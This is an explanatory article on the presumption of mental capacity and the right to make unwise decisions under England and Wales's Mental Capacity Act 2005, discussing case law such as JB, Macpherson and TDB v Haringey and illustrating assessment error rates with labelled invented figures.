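# The legal presumption of mental capacity and the right to make unwise decisions

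## What mental capacity means in law

In law, mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. An adult who has capacity may refuse an operation, give away their savings or move house without having to justify the decision. If an adult lacks it, someone else may have to decide for them. Many legal systems use the concept, and some call it "competence". In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs it and applies to people aged 16 and over. Under the Act, a person must be presumed to have capacity unless shown to lack it, and must not be treated as lacking it merely because they make an unwise decision.

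In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), decided by Mr Justice Peter Jackson, an NHS trust asked the court to let its surgeons amputate the leg of a 62-year-old woman, JB. She had been diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia in her twenties. She also had poorly controlled diabetes and smoked heavily, and in the summer of 2013 her right foot became gangrenous. By the end of January 2014 the foot had mummified and come off, leaving an open wound. The surgeons wanted to amputate higher up so they could close the wound before it became infected. JB agreed on some days and refused on others. She signed a consent form on 4 February. Two days later the trust applied for a declaration that she lacked capacity, and for permission to sedate her if she resisted.

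JB's doctors had disagreed about her capacity for months. During an earlier admission, some thought she lacked it and others thought she was making an unwise decision. One clinical psychologist considered the question in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions. The surgeons agreed that she needed an operation, though they repeatedly changed their minds about where to cut. The first legal question, however, was whether JB had the capacity to decide for herself. If she did, she had an absolute right to refuse, as Jackson put it, "regardless of the wisdom or consequences of the decision"; otherwise, the court could decide for her.

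### The five principles and the test

Section 1 of the Act consists of five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that the person lacks it (the presumption of capacity).
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed (the support principle).
3. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision" (the unwise-decision rule).
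4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting or deciding, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom less.

The first three principles bear on whether a person has capacity, and anyone who disputes it must prove the lack of capacity on the balance of probabilities. How much the support principle demands varies with the circumstances. The Legal Action Group's *Statutory principles (section 1)*, a text for practitioners, contrasts an unconscious crash victim, whom nobody can practicably help to decide anything, with a person with a learning disability who wants to make a will. If there is no hurry, it hardly matters that the second person could not make a will today, because someone can break the information into smaller pieces,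 draw pictures and come back every week for months.

Section 2 of the Act defines incapacity. A person lacks capacity in a matter if, when the decision has to be made, he cannot make it himself because his mind or brain is impaired or is not working as it should. The impairment may be temporary. A person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour cannot on their own establish a lack of capacity.

Section 3 then supplies the meaning of "unable to make a decision", and this is the part that lawyers call the functional test. A person is unable to decide if he cannot do any one of four things:

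- understand the information relevant to the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it as part of making the decision;
- communicate the decision, by talking, sign language or any other means.

Parliament set a low threshold for the first two requirements, understanding and retaining information. A person meets them if they can understand an explanation given in simple language or with visual aids and remember it for a short time.

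The dispute about JB was mostly over whether she could weigh information. Her community psychiatrist, Dr O, thought she took in some of what the doctors told her, but that her habit of minimising and disbelieving it compromised her ability to weigh it. A second psychiatrist, Dr Prabhakaran, discussed the possible amputations with her and found that she understood the main benefits and risks of each, including the risk of death. She paused for a long time before answering, partly because of her schizophrenia in his view, but given time she could reason and say what she wanted. She had "a horror of the whole thing", but if there had to be an operation, she wanted to keep more of her leg and have a hope of walking. Jackson required only the broad, general understanding expected of the population at large, and warned against mistaking avoidance or vacillation, common responses to a horrible choice,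 for incapacity. He ruled that she had capacity. IBTimes UK reported in *West Midlands Woman Whose Foot 'Fell Off' Wins Right to Keep Her Gangrenous Leg* that he accepted that she had paranoid schizophrenia and lacked insight into it, but not that this took away her ability to decide about surgery.

In a more recent case, the court reached the opposite result and authorised surgery. LE, a 46-year-old woman who also had schizophrenia and diabetes, developed severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, in *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026), she asked to delay the operation because she believed that the dead tissue was "dirt" and that washing could resolve the infection. Another firm, Nelsons, reports in *When Autonomy meets Urgency in Medical Decisions* that she was found to lack capacity on 21 October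 2025 and that the hospital applied to court on 6 November. Both women had schizophrenia and resisted much the same treatment, but only JB was allowed to refuse it. JB understood what the surgeons were offering and hated it, whereas LE, on these accounts, did not believe she had the condition they wanted to treat.

A false belief does not always mean that a person lacks capacity. In *Re C*, a case that predates the Act and closely resembles JB's, a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. He had delusions of an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient, and he was sure that God would not let him die. The judge still found that he had the capacity to refuse. In *Taking capacity seriously*, Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019) trace part of the functional test to that judgment, which divided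 decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. Section 3 does not separately require belief, so a delusion counts against someone only if it stops them from doing one of the four things on the list.

### One decision at one time

Under the Act, a person has or lacks capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, not in general. They may be able to make some decisions and not others, and may be able to make a decision on Tuesday that they could not make on Monday. An assessor therefore has to identify the decision before asking whether the person can make it.

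Defining the matter to be decided is harder than it sounds, and the definition can determine the outcome of a case. The Supreme Court's judgment in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) concerned a different JB, an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships with women and who, in a psychologist's opinion, posed a risk of sexually assaulting them. The trial judge defined the matter as *consenting* to sexual relations. Under that definition, the man did not need to understand that his partner also had to consent, so his failure to understand this did not show that he lacked capacity. The Court of Appeal redefined the matter as *engaging in* sexual relations, and the Supreme Court agreed. Although the man's abilities were the same under both definitions, the other person's consent was now part of the information he had to understand, retain and use or weigh.

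The court also said that an assessor may not expect a person whose capacity is in doubt to foresee more consequences than other people do, or to analyse them in more detail, because this would restrict the person's autonomy.

### Diagnosis, outcome and function

Parliament could have defined incapacity in other ways. The Supreme Court set out three approaches that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, had considered before the Act.

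Under the *outcome* approach, the content of a decision determines whether the person had capacity to make it. A choice that conflicts with conventional wisdom or the assessor's own values is incompetent by definition. Jackson saw signs of this approach in JB's case. One surgeon had written that there was now a "window of opportunity" because JB had become cooperative and had consented. Jackson thought there was a danger that doctors would judge her capacity by whether she took their advice.

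Under the *status* approach, a person's capacity depends on whether they belong to a category defined by age, place of residence or diagnosis. The rule that nobody under 18 may vote works this way, and it is easy to apply. A similar rule about schizophrenia would have decided JB's case on her diagnosis, without anyone having to talk to her.

The *function* approach looks at how the person reaches the decision. Parliament broadly chose this approach. The Law Commission had already reported in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making: A New Jurisdiction* (1993) that a large majority of respondents to its earlier paper favoured a functional test, though they also complained that the existing tests were neither clear nor widely understood.

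Alongside its functional test, the Act keeps one element of the status approach, the requirement of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Law Commission found the arguments about this requirement finely balanced. Its case against a diagnostic hurdle included the risk that people would assume incapacity as soon as they heard the diagnosis, the stigma of the label, and the exclusion of people who have no discernible condition but still need protection. One respondent called the medical tag superfluous to the legal and moral issues. The Commission argued in favour of the hurdle that a functional test is hard to define and apply and should not be the only test. It also pointed to the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state that detains someone for unsoundness of mind needs objective medical evidence. The consultation responses seem to have weighed heavily. Respondents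 reported more distress from the overuse of protective powers than from the stigma of the words "mental disorder", and the hurdle offered some protection to people who fail to manage their lives out of eccentricity or lack of inclination.

The hurdle does protect eccentrics, because someone with a healthy brain cannot lack capacity under the Act, however badly he decides. It does not protect JB or anyone else who already has a diagnosis, and whose capacity therefore depends entirely on the functional test. Parliament also set the hurdle lower than the Commission had first proposed. "An impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain" need not be a recognised psychiatric condition, and it covers someone who is unconscious after an accident.

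Two further rules limit the weight given to a diagnosis. First, the impairment must *cause* the inability to decide, so it is not enough for a person to have dementia and also to be unable to decide. Second, assessors must ask whether the person can make the decision before asking whether an impairment is the reason they cannot. The official Code of Practice told assessors to look for an impairment first, but in 2013 the Court of Appeal held that this order was wrong, as Ruck Keene and colleagues explain, and the Supreme Court has since confirmed the correct order. An assessor who starts with the diagnosis risks making the assumption that the Law Commission's respondents feared.

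### Best interests and the Court of Protection

A person's best interests become relevant only after a finding that they lack capacity. Even if the judge in JB's case had thought amputation overwhelmingly good for her, that would not have justified ordering it once he had found that she could decide for herself.

Parliament did not define "best interests", but section 4 of the Act lists the steps decision-makers must follow. They must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and encourage the person to take part in the decision. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the decision. Where practicable, they must consult carers and others with an interest in the person's welfare. The resulting decision can differ greatly from medical advice. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015),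 the same Mr Justice Jackson met a man who lacked capacity and was refusing an amputation he needed to survive. Jackson held that operating against the man's will was not in his best interests, and according to the *Wye Valley case note* (2016), he put significant weight on the man's wishes and feelings. Unlike JB's refusal, which settled the matter, Mr B's was one consideration, though a heavy one, in a decision that belonged to the judge.

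Most such decisions never go before a judge. Section 5 protects a carer or clinician who takes reasonable steps to establish whether a person lacks capacity, and who reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in the person's best interests. The carer or clinician then has the same legal protection as if the person had consented. This protection does not cover negligence, and restraint must meet extra conditions. Nurses, care workers, social workers and relatives therefore assess capacity all the time, often for matters as small as washing.

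Disputes that reach a judge go to the Court of Protection, a specialist court that rules on capacity and can then make the decision itself or appoint a deputy to make it. Ruck Keene and colleagues studied 40 published cases from the court's first ten years in which the parties disagreed about someone's capacity. The judge found that the person had capacity in 13 cases, lacked it in 22, and had it for some issues but not others in 5. Judges most often found incapacity because the person could not use or weigh information. These were contested cases with published judgments, so we can infer little from these proportions about ordinary assessments on a ward.

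In the 2026 ruling in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, covered by Solicitors Journal, Lord Justice Baker rejected a hospital trust's claim that it could withhold life-sustaining treatment from a patient on clinical grounds without involving a judge. If disagreement persists after discussion or mediation, the NHS body must take the case to court and pay for it, but the court cannot compel clinicians to give treatment they consider inappropriate.

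### How the Act came about

Before the Act, the common law, which judges make through their decisions, already presumed that an adult had full legal capacity unless someone proved otherwise. But English law lacked a way to make decisions for adults without capacity. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Mental Incapacity*, the Law Society had pressed for a review in 1986, and in 1989 the case *Re F* drew public attention to the lack of any procedure for a person or court to take a medical decision on behalf of an adult who could not take it.

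The Commission began work that year. The Legal Action Group, in *The Law Commission's work*, names Brenda Hoggett, later Lady Hale, as an important driver of the reform. In its first paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making: An Overview* (1991), the Commission noted that greater freedom might mean actively encouraging people to take risks, and asked whether mentally incapacitated people came to more harm from too much care or from too little. Its final report, published in 1995, included a draft Bill that would put the common-law presumption into statute.

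Ministers then consulted again, and a government Bill did not appear until 2003. It contained no statement of principles. Letts (2005), in *Mental Capacity Act 2005: The Statutory Principles and Best Interests Test*, reports that a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament objected. The committee thought lawyers might be able to work out the principles from the opening clauses, but most of the people who would have to use the legislation were not lawyers. It cited Scotland's Adults with Incapacity Act of 2000, which begins with five general principles, and the government agreed to include principles in the Bill.

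The Mental Capacity Act 2005 borrowed more of the Scottish Act's form than its content. The Scottish Act leaves the presumption of capacity to the common law, and its drafters deliberately avoided the phrase "best interests", which they thought vague and too closely tied to the law on children. The support principle has its own history in England. The Law Commission at first proposed only "reasonable attempts" to understand people who had trouble communicating, but respondents said this was too weak. The 2005 Act came into force in 2007, and the new Court of Protection began work that October.

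## How the presumption works and when it gives way

The presumption of capacity is rebuttable, meaning that everyone must treat it as true until someone proves otherwise. A hospital can displace it by showing that a particular patient is unable to decide about an operation. Other presumptions are conclusive, meaning that no evidence can displace them. For example, English law presumes that a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime, even if a prosecutor could show that a particular nine-year-old knew what he was doing.

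The presumption determines the outcome when evidence about a person's capacity is missing or evenly balanced. In that situation, under the Act, whoever says that the person lacks capacity loses. The presumption applies equally to a chess champion and to someone with advanced dementia, even though they are not equally likely to understand a tenancy agreement, so it is not evidence of what either person can understand.

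### What the challenger must prove

The balance of probabilities is the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. A judge who puts the chance of incapacity at 55% must therefore find that the person lacks capacity. The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because it decides cases where the evidence is evenly balanced or absent, but gives way when the evidence of incapacity is modestly stronger.

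In *Lioubov Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, Mrs Justice Theis (2025), Vice President of the Court of Protection, called the presumption "a fundamental safeguard of human autonomy" and said that rebutting it requires "cogent, clear and carefully analysed information". She was probably asking for good evidence rather than setting a higher standard of proof, since she applied the balance of probabilities in the same judgment. Whether more serious decisions should require stronger proof is a separate dispute.

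Anyone who challenges a person's capacity must give evidence about whether support would help the person decide, as well as about the inability to decide and the impairment causing it. In *V v R* (2011), a judge accepted that a claimant with an impairment had trouble weighing evidence and making decisions about her lawsuit. But he saw "difficulties rather than a straightforward inability" and thought careful, structured help could ease them, so he was not satisfied that she lacked capacity.

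There is a limit to what support can achieve. *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) highlights *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS* (2025), in which Mr Justice Cobb considered a person who could make a sound decision only within a continuous and largely compulsory framework of protections and restrictions. Cobb thought that such a decision lacked the self-determination that capacity involves. So someone challenging the presumption need not show that the person would be unable to make the decision under every possible arrangement, including one that amounts to containment.

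Section 2(3) bars inferring incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour. A psychiatrist can still cite a diagnosis as evidence, but has to explain how it stops the person from deciding. In *Cannon v Bar Standards Board* (2023), a woman appealing against the findings of a professional disciplinary tribunal said she had lacked the capacity to take part in its proceedings. Her psychiatrist had seen only some of her medical records and had not examined what she did during the case. The Court of Appeal thought the psychiatric opinion amounted to an assertion that she had post-traumatic stress disorder and therefore lacked capacity, which was no basis for rebutting the presumption.

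A diagnosis can also decide the outcome indirectly, if the person has to recognise their impairment to be found capable. In *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), the first judge treated a man's mental impairments as part of the information he needed to understand and weigh when deciding where to live and what care to accept. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures*, Theis held on appeal that this set too high a standard and made the reasoning circular. Many people with a mental impairment do not recognise that they have one. If the test requires them to, the impairment both causes them to fail and is used to explain the failure, so a finding of incapacity becomes close to inevitable.

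### Strong views, difficult behaviour and a refused assessment

Lioubov Macpherson's daughter, whom the courts call FP, has paranoid schizophrenia and lives in a placement approved by the Court of Protection. Macpherson believes the professionals treating FP are corrupt and conspiring to torture her. She posted material about her daughter online, and in 2022 Mr Justice Poole ordered her to take it down and not post any more. In January 2023 he gave her a suspended 28-day sentence for disobeying. She moved to France that September and started posting again. On 22 January 2024, at a hearing she attended remotely and without a lawyer, Poole sentenced her to three months for the new breaches and activated the suspended sentence, about four months in all.

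She appealed, but after meeting her in November 2024, her own lawyers doubted that she had the capacity to conduct the appeal. When she declined to see a psychiatrist, they obtained the Court of Appeal's permission to have one assess her from documents alone. The Official Solicitor, a public official who acts in litigation for people unable to act for themselves, argued that she lacked capacity. Sunderland City Council, which had brought the contempt proceedings against her, argued that she had it. In Macpherson, the Court of Appeal agreed with the council.

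The psychiatrist described an intelligent and articulate woman who could understand and retain information. But he thought her persecutory beliefs were so fixed that she could not use or weigh what her lawyers told her about the case, and that they might amount to a delusional disorder. Counsel for the Official Solicitor added that she kept returning to her daughter's care, although her lawyers had repeatedly told her that the appeal concerned only her prison sentence. The Court of Appeal had also switched off her microphone several times because she would not stop talking.

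Theis gave the psychiatrist's report limited weight. Some of its defects came from the constraints the psychiatrist worked under. He had no medical records, had not interviewed anyone who knew Macpherson, and had not met her, though he normally spends between an hour and a half and two hours with the person he is assessing. His only previous assessments on paper were of whether people who had since died had been capable of making a will. He could have avoided other defects. He used "may", "possibly" and "on the balance of probabilities" interchangeably, did not properly consider what support might have helped, and quoted documents at length without analysing them. The judgment therefore does not rule out rebutting the presumption with a report written from papers. A more careful report by someone who had the medical records might have carried more weight.

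Macpherson's history as a litigant counted heavily against the psychiatrist's conclusion. She had held much the same views since at least 2020, through several sets of proceedings. Lawyers who represented her in December 2022 and January 2023 were satisfied that she had capacity. In May 2023 she represented herself in the Court of Appeal against the suspended sentence, on grounds she had drafted, and the court called her oral submissions comprehensive. If her beliefs made her unable to conduct an appeal in 2025, it is hard to see how she managed a similar one two years earlier. The psychiatrist suggested that the beliefs might have become more entrenched, but Theis found no evidence of this.

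Macpherson's behaviour did not prove that she lacked capacity. Theis observed that many litigants are hard to manage and hold strong views, and that judges can deal with them by limiting the length of their documents and their speaking time. She warned against conflating such behaviour with a lack of capacity. She also held that Macpherson's fixed views did not amount to a mental impairment, so the case against her failed on both parts of the test. Cobb had reached a similar result in 2014 in the case of a man whose communications showed a "profound mistrust of authority".

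Counsel for the Official Solicitor had argued that Macpherson's refusal to be assessed was evidence of incapacity. He said she knew the psychiatrist was independent, so her reasons for refusing were illogical and fitted the diagnosis. Theis did not adopt this argument. She treated the missing interview as a weakness in the case for incapacity, which is consistent with the burden of proof being on whoever alleges it. If refusing an assessment counted as a sign of incapacity, people would in effect have to prove their capacity whenever someone asked. The drawback of Theis's approach is that a person who lacks capacity can make this harder to prove by refusing to be assessed.

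### Capacity in the past

Theis also had to decide whether Macpherson had the capacity to conduct her own case on 22 January 2024, sixteen months before the judgment. Courts often have to assess past capacity, for instance when relatives dispute a will or a power of attorney. The presumption applies to the earlier date too, and the burden of proof stays the same even as memories fade and records disappear. Challengers who wait are therefore likely to find the presumption harder to rebut.

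The Court of Appeal considered the evidence for such cases in *Johnston v Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025), where a man's capacity over several years was in issue. It repeated a list that Poole had drawn up in a 2022 case about a power of attorney. Ideally, a court would have medical evidence, capacity assessments or care records from around the relevant date, and accounts from carers and family. It would also have a present-day assessment by a suitably qualified person, giving a reasoned opinion about the earlier date based on all of that material.

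Very little of this existed for Macpherson. The psychiatrist reasoned backwards, saying that her beliefs were present in documents from 2021 and 2022 and that her mental state had not changed much. During his oral evidence, he changed his conclusion about January 2024 from incapacity to "50/50" and back to incapacity. An even chance would not have been enough to rebut the presumption. His claim that her condition had barely changed also weakened his conclusion, because it made her competent performance in May 2023 evidence of capacity in January 2024. Poole had recorded that she was keen to argue her case at the January hearing and had ample opportunity to do so. Theis found that she had capacity then and still had it.

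Past capacity does not always have to be assessed. Where it is in doubt, others may be able to help the person make the decision again now, as suggested in the draft of a new Code of Practice that the government published for consultation in 2022 (Spencer-Lane, *Guide to the draft MCA code of practice*). This is not possible if the person has died or can no longer decide.

### Presuming capacity and declining to inquire

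In Macpherson's case a court examined the evidence and found it insufficient, but professionals sometimes cite the presumption as a reason for not gathering evidence at all. The Employment Appeal Tribunal dealt with this in *Royal Bank of Scotland v AB* (2020), a case about capacity to conduct tribunal proceedings. It said that where there is legitimate doubt, nobody may use the presumption "to avoid taking responsibility for assessing and determining capacity", and that doing so would fail to respect the person's autonomy "in a different way". Ruck Keene and colleagues advise professionals to treat this statement as a qualification to the official Code's account of the presumption.

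Leaving someone alone can fail to respect their autonomy, as the tribunal's remark suggests. Suppose a woman with dementia tells a social worker that she needs no help at home, and he writes "presumed to have capacity" and closes the file. If she did not understand what help he was offering, she never made a decision for him to respect. She also missed the explanations, pictures and return visits that the support principle would have required, and which might have enabled her to decide.

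The law requires different amounts of evidence at different stages, and Macpherson's case went through all of them. Her lawyers' concerns after one meeting were enough to justify seeking an assessment. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal made an interim declaration under section 48 of the Act, which requires only "reason to believe" that a person lacks capacity. As another judge has said of the section, "belief is different from proof". In May 2025 Theis required proof of incapacity on the balance of probabilities and did not find it. That does not by itself make the earlier steps mistakes, because nobody could obtain proof if they needed it before they could inquire.

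### TDB v Haringey

In September 2026, the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy reported a Court of Appeal ruling, *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, on when a council must inquire. The case concerned T, a man in his mid-twenties with ADHD, autism and a personality disorder. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects challenge to lawfulness of Care Act assessment*, the High Court judge described him as charming and likeable but sometimes violent, and as having particular difficulty with daily tasks and social interaction. He was living in a specialist forensic placement. In May 2024 the council and its learning disability service decided that he had no learning disability and could no longer use the service.

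Meanwhile, the council's social workers were assessing T under the Care Act 2014, which governs how councils in England establish what care and support an adult needs. They finished in December 2024, without having assessed his capacity, and found that he needed a high level of support with daily life and specialist input to manage his autism and sexual relationships.

T challenged the assessment in the High Court, arguing among other things that the council should have assessed his capacity and consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist who specialised in capacity relating to sexual relations. Judge Bird dismissed the claim in August 2025. He said that T was "entitled to the important presumption of capacity" and that nothing suggested cause for concern about T's capacity to make a specific decision once he had been offered appropriate support. The council was therefore entitled to go ahead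 without a capacity assessment.

The presumption alone does not support that conclusion. It required the council to treat T as having capacity unless someone established that he lacked it, but it did not settle whether anyone should check. The conclusion therefore depends on the judge's other point, that there was no cause for concern, which is hard to reconcile with the facts. The social workers thought T needed specialist help with sexual relationships. He also brought his claim through a litigation friend, someone who conducts a case for a child or for an adult who lacks the capacity to conduct it. That does not prove T lacked capacity in 2024, because conducting a lawsuit differs from deciding about care and the claim came after the assessment, but it is the kind of fact that should make a council question whether he had capacity.

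Judge Bird refused permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal heard the case on 16 June 2026, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *TDB by his Litigation Friend NP (Appellant/Claimant) v London Borough of Haringey* (2026). The mental health charity Mind intervened in support of T. The court allowed the appeal, and Lord Justice Baker gave the only reasoned judgment. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), he ruled that whenever there is reason to doubt the capacity of someone whose needs a council is assessing under the Care Act, an appropriately qualified professional must assess their capacity before the council completes the needs assessment.

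Baker gave five reasons, all drawn from the Care Act and the rules made under it:

1. The Act defines well-being to include a person's control over their daily life, their work or education and their relationships. A council cannot evaluate these properly without knowing whether the person is able to make decisions about them.
2. A council must begin by assuming that the individual is the best judge of their own well-being. It must also consider their wishes, help them take part and keep restrictions to a minimum. To do this it needs a clear understanding of what the person can decide.
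3. Several of the council's duties depend expressly on capacity. It must normally respect an adult's refusal of a needs assessment, but if the adult lacks the capacity to refuse, it must carry out the assessment when that is in their best interests. Capacity also affects which other people the council has to involve.
4. Regulations made in 2014 require the council to conduct the assessment so that the person can participate as effectively as possible, and to give them information in a form they can use. What that takes also depends on their capacity.
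5. The statutory guidance tells councils to assess capacity when they have a concern about a person's ability to make a specific decision.

The third reason seems the strongest. Suppose a man tells a council that he does not want his needs assessed. The council must generally leave him alone if he has capacity, but may have to go ahead despite his refusal if he lacks it. If the council has reason to doubt his capacity but declines to look into it, it does not know which duty it owes him, and it cannot find out by relying on the presumption.

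The court acknowledged that the ruling might mean more work for councils and some extra costs. Baker answered that assessing capacity makes an accurate assessment of the person's needs more likely, which he said could only be a benefit. That is a fair answer where there is real doubt about capacity, but it gives councils little guidance on what other work to drop to pay for the additional assessments. He also called Mind's evidence about deficiencies in practice "concerning".

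The ruling concerns Care Act assessments, but according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy, Baker's observations are equally relevant to other professionals whose functions may involve a person's capacity. Much now depends on what counts as a reason to doubt capacity. If Judge Bird had been right that there was no cause for concern about T, the Court of Appeal's rule would have let the council proceed as he did.

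### Considering and assessing

Assessing someone's capacity may seem inconsistent with the legal presumption that they have it, because an assessment implies doubt.

The presumption of capacity works much like the presumption of innocence in criminal law. The police may question a suspect even though he is presumed innocent until proved guilty, because the presumption governs how the state treats him before a verdict and does not require detectives to believe he is innocent. Similarly, a nurse who doubts that a patient understands an operation may ask him questions about it. Until someone shows that the patient lacks capacity, the decision to consent or refuse is his.

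The 2022 draft Code distinguished between considering capacity and assessing it. Spencer-Lane reports that considering capacity means asking whether there is a proper reason to doubt that the person can make the decision in question. An assessment is necessary only if there is such a reason. A professional may need to consider capacity when someone proposes to do something unwise or well out of character. According to the draft, failing to consider it can do as much harm as hastily concluding that the person lacks it. Considering capacity need not involve an interview, and the person may never know it happened.

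The distinction is useful, but the terms are not yet used consistently. Ruck Keene and colleagues write that where there is good reason to doubt someone's capacity, it needs to be "considered", by which they mean applying the functional test. The draft Code calls this assessing. The draft also has no legal force. The government never took it forward, and when Ruck Keene and colleagues wrote in November 2025, the original 2007 Code was still in force, with no clear date for a replacement.

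The 2007 *Code of Practice* gives examples of what may prompt an assessment. The person's behaviour or circumstances may raise a doubt, or somebody else may express concern. A diagnosed impairment may also prompt one if the person has already been shown to lack capacity for other decisions. Section 2(3) limits what anyone may conclude from any of these. A woman's confusion about the date may justify asking whether she understands her tenancy agreement, but it does not show that she does not understand it.

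### When someone does not want an assessment

In general, nobody can force a person to undergo a capacity assessment. The *Code of Practice* tells assessors to explain why they want to carry one out and what might follow from a refusal, and not to use threats. If the person lacks the capacity to agree or refuse, the assessment can normally go ahead if they do not object and it is in their best interests. An assessor may therefore need to judge whether the person has the capacity to consent to the assessment itself. The presumption applies to that decision too, so the assessor cannot disregard a refusal just because the person's capacity to make some other decision is in doubt.

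Ruck Keene and colleagues discourage professionals from saying that someone is "refusing to be assessed", because the difficulty may lie with the assessor. They cite Poole's guidance to expert witnesses in *AMDC v AG* (2020). If a person will not engage, an expert need not go mechanically through every question when doing so would be futile or upsetting. But the report should record how the expert tried to help the person take part and what other approaches they used. The expert might also ask other people how best to engage the person, and consider whether tailored education or support would make a difference.

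If nothing works, the responsibility for resolving the doubt remains. The 2007 Code suggests that when someone will not open the front door, the only recourse is the Mental Health Act, under which doctors can detain people in hospital. Ruck Keene and colleagues say this is wrong. A council can apply to the Court of Protection if there is reason to believe the person lacks capacity, and circumstantial evidence may be enough. The court can then decide on further steps. However, as Macpherson's case shows, a belief that is sufficient to begin proceedings may no longer be justified by the end of them.

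### Why inquiry should wait for a reason

Assessing everyone's capacity would be expensive and intrusive, and even a good assessment produces many wrong results when few of the people tested lack capacity. These problems weigh against universal assessment, although it would avoid the awkwardness of singling people out and leave no one who lacked capacity unexamined.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessment gives the right answer 90% of the time, both for people who have capacity and for people who lack it. Assessors use it on two groups of 1,000 people. They test the first group routinely, and 5% of them lack capacity. They test the second group because someone had a good reason to doubt each person's capacity, and 40% of them lack it.

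| Invented figures, per 1,000 people tested | Routine testing (5% lack capacity) | Testing for a reason (40% lack capacity) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lack capacity, and the assessor finds this | 45 | 360 |
| Have capacity, but the assessor finds that they lack it | 95 | 60 |
| All findings of incapacity | 140 | 420 |
| Share of those findings that are wrong | 68% | 14% |
| Lack capacity, but the assessor misses it | 5 | 40 |

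The assessment is equally accurate in both groups. But so many people in the first group have capacity that the 10% of them wrongly found to lack it outnumber all the people who do lack it. About two-thirds of those found to lack capacity in the first group would therefore lose the right to decide by mistake, compared with about one in seven in the second.

With these figures, a finding of incapacity is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 10% of the people tested lack capacity. In the routinely tested group, a person found incapable has only a 32% chance of actually lacking capacity, so the finding alone could not meet the standard of proof, which is the balance of probabilities. If a second assessment agreed with the first, the chance would rise to 81%, provided the two assessments' errors were independent. They often would not be, because a second assessor is likely to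 read the first one's notes and may share the same assumptions.

There is no agreed way to establish who "truly" lacks capacity, so nobody can say whether 90% is too high. A reason to doubt someone's capacity helps only if it relates to their ability to decide. Testing everyone who has a psychiatric diagnosis or irritates staff might produce a group much more like the first than the second.

By the same figures, if professionals declined to assess people in the second group despite having good reason for doubt, 400 in every 1,000 would be left without the protection the Act intends for them, compared with the 40 whom the assessment misses. Some people who lack capacity give no obvious reason to check. One reader commenting on Spencer-Lane's guide complained that the draft Code did not make clear that capacity matters just as much when a person agrees with the care team. Staff readily notice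 a patient who refuses an operation, but they can easily assume that a patient who agrees to one has made a decision, even if that patient does not understand what the surgeon will do.

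## The right to make an unwise decision

Section 1(4) of the Act, the unwise-decision rule, forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". It does not mention a right to decide unwisely, which comes from older law. Under that law, nobody may treat a capable adult without consent, whatever the adult's reasons for refusing. In *Re T*, a 1992 case about a refused blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said those reasons could be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), Jackson said that a capable adult's decision to refuse treatment "does not have to be justified to anyone". Section 1(4) is narrower. It protects people while others are still working out whether they have capacity, because the right would mean little if people could lose it merely by making an unwise decision.

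### What "merely" rules out

Suppose a woman with early dementia gives £5,000 to a man she met last month. Her son cannot argue that she lacks capacity just because the gift was foolish. But if the gift makes him wonder whether she knows how much money she has left, he can ask her. If she thinks £5,000 is about a week's pension, her confusion is evidence of incapacity, and the gift can count as evidence alongside it.

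Judges sometimes put the rule more strongly. In the Court of Protection's *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald said that the outcome of a decision "is not relevant" to capacity. In the next paragraph he said that an unwise refusal of treatment is not "of itself" evidence of incapacity, so it could still count alongside something else. The two statements are compatible if the first means only that the badness of the outcome is irrelevant. How the choice fits with the person's own beliefs and aims can still matter. If a man says he wants above all to live, refuses the only treatment that could save him and cannot see any conflict, an assessor has reason to doubt that he is using the information. The assessor would not have that reason if he refused the same treatment because he would rather die, even though the choice is equally dangerous.

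The UK government's *Draft MCA Code of Practice* states the rule more weakly than the Act does. According to its summary, people should not "automatically" take an unwise decision to mean that someone lacks capacity. An assessor who thinks about a refusal for an hour, and then finds incapacity because of the refusal alone, has not done so automatically but has still broken the Act's rule.

How much a choice adds to other evidence of incapacity depends on how often capable people make the same choice. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 patients in a group of 1,000 lack capacity, and that 30% of them refuse an amputation, compared with 20% of the other 900. Of the 210 refusals, 30 would come from patients who lack capacity, so learning that a patient refused would raise the chance that he lacks capacity from 10% to about 14%. That might justify another question or two, but it is far from proof.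 In this group, a refusal alone would make incapacity more likely than not only if patients who lack capacity refused more than nine times as often as those who have it.

### Uncharacteristic, repeated and unexplained choices

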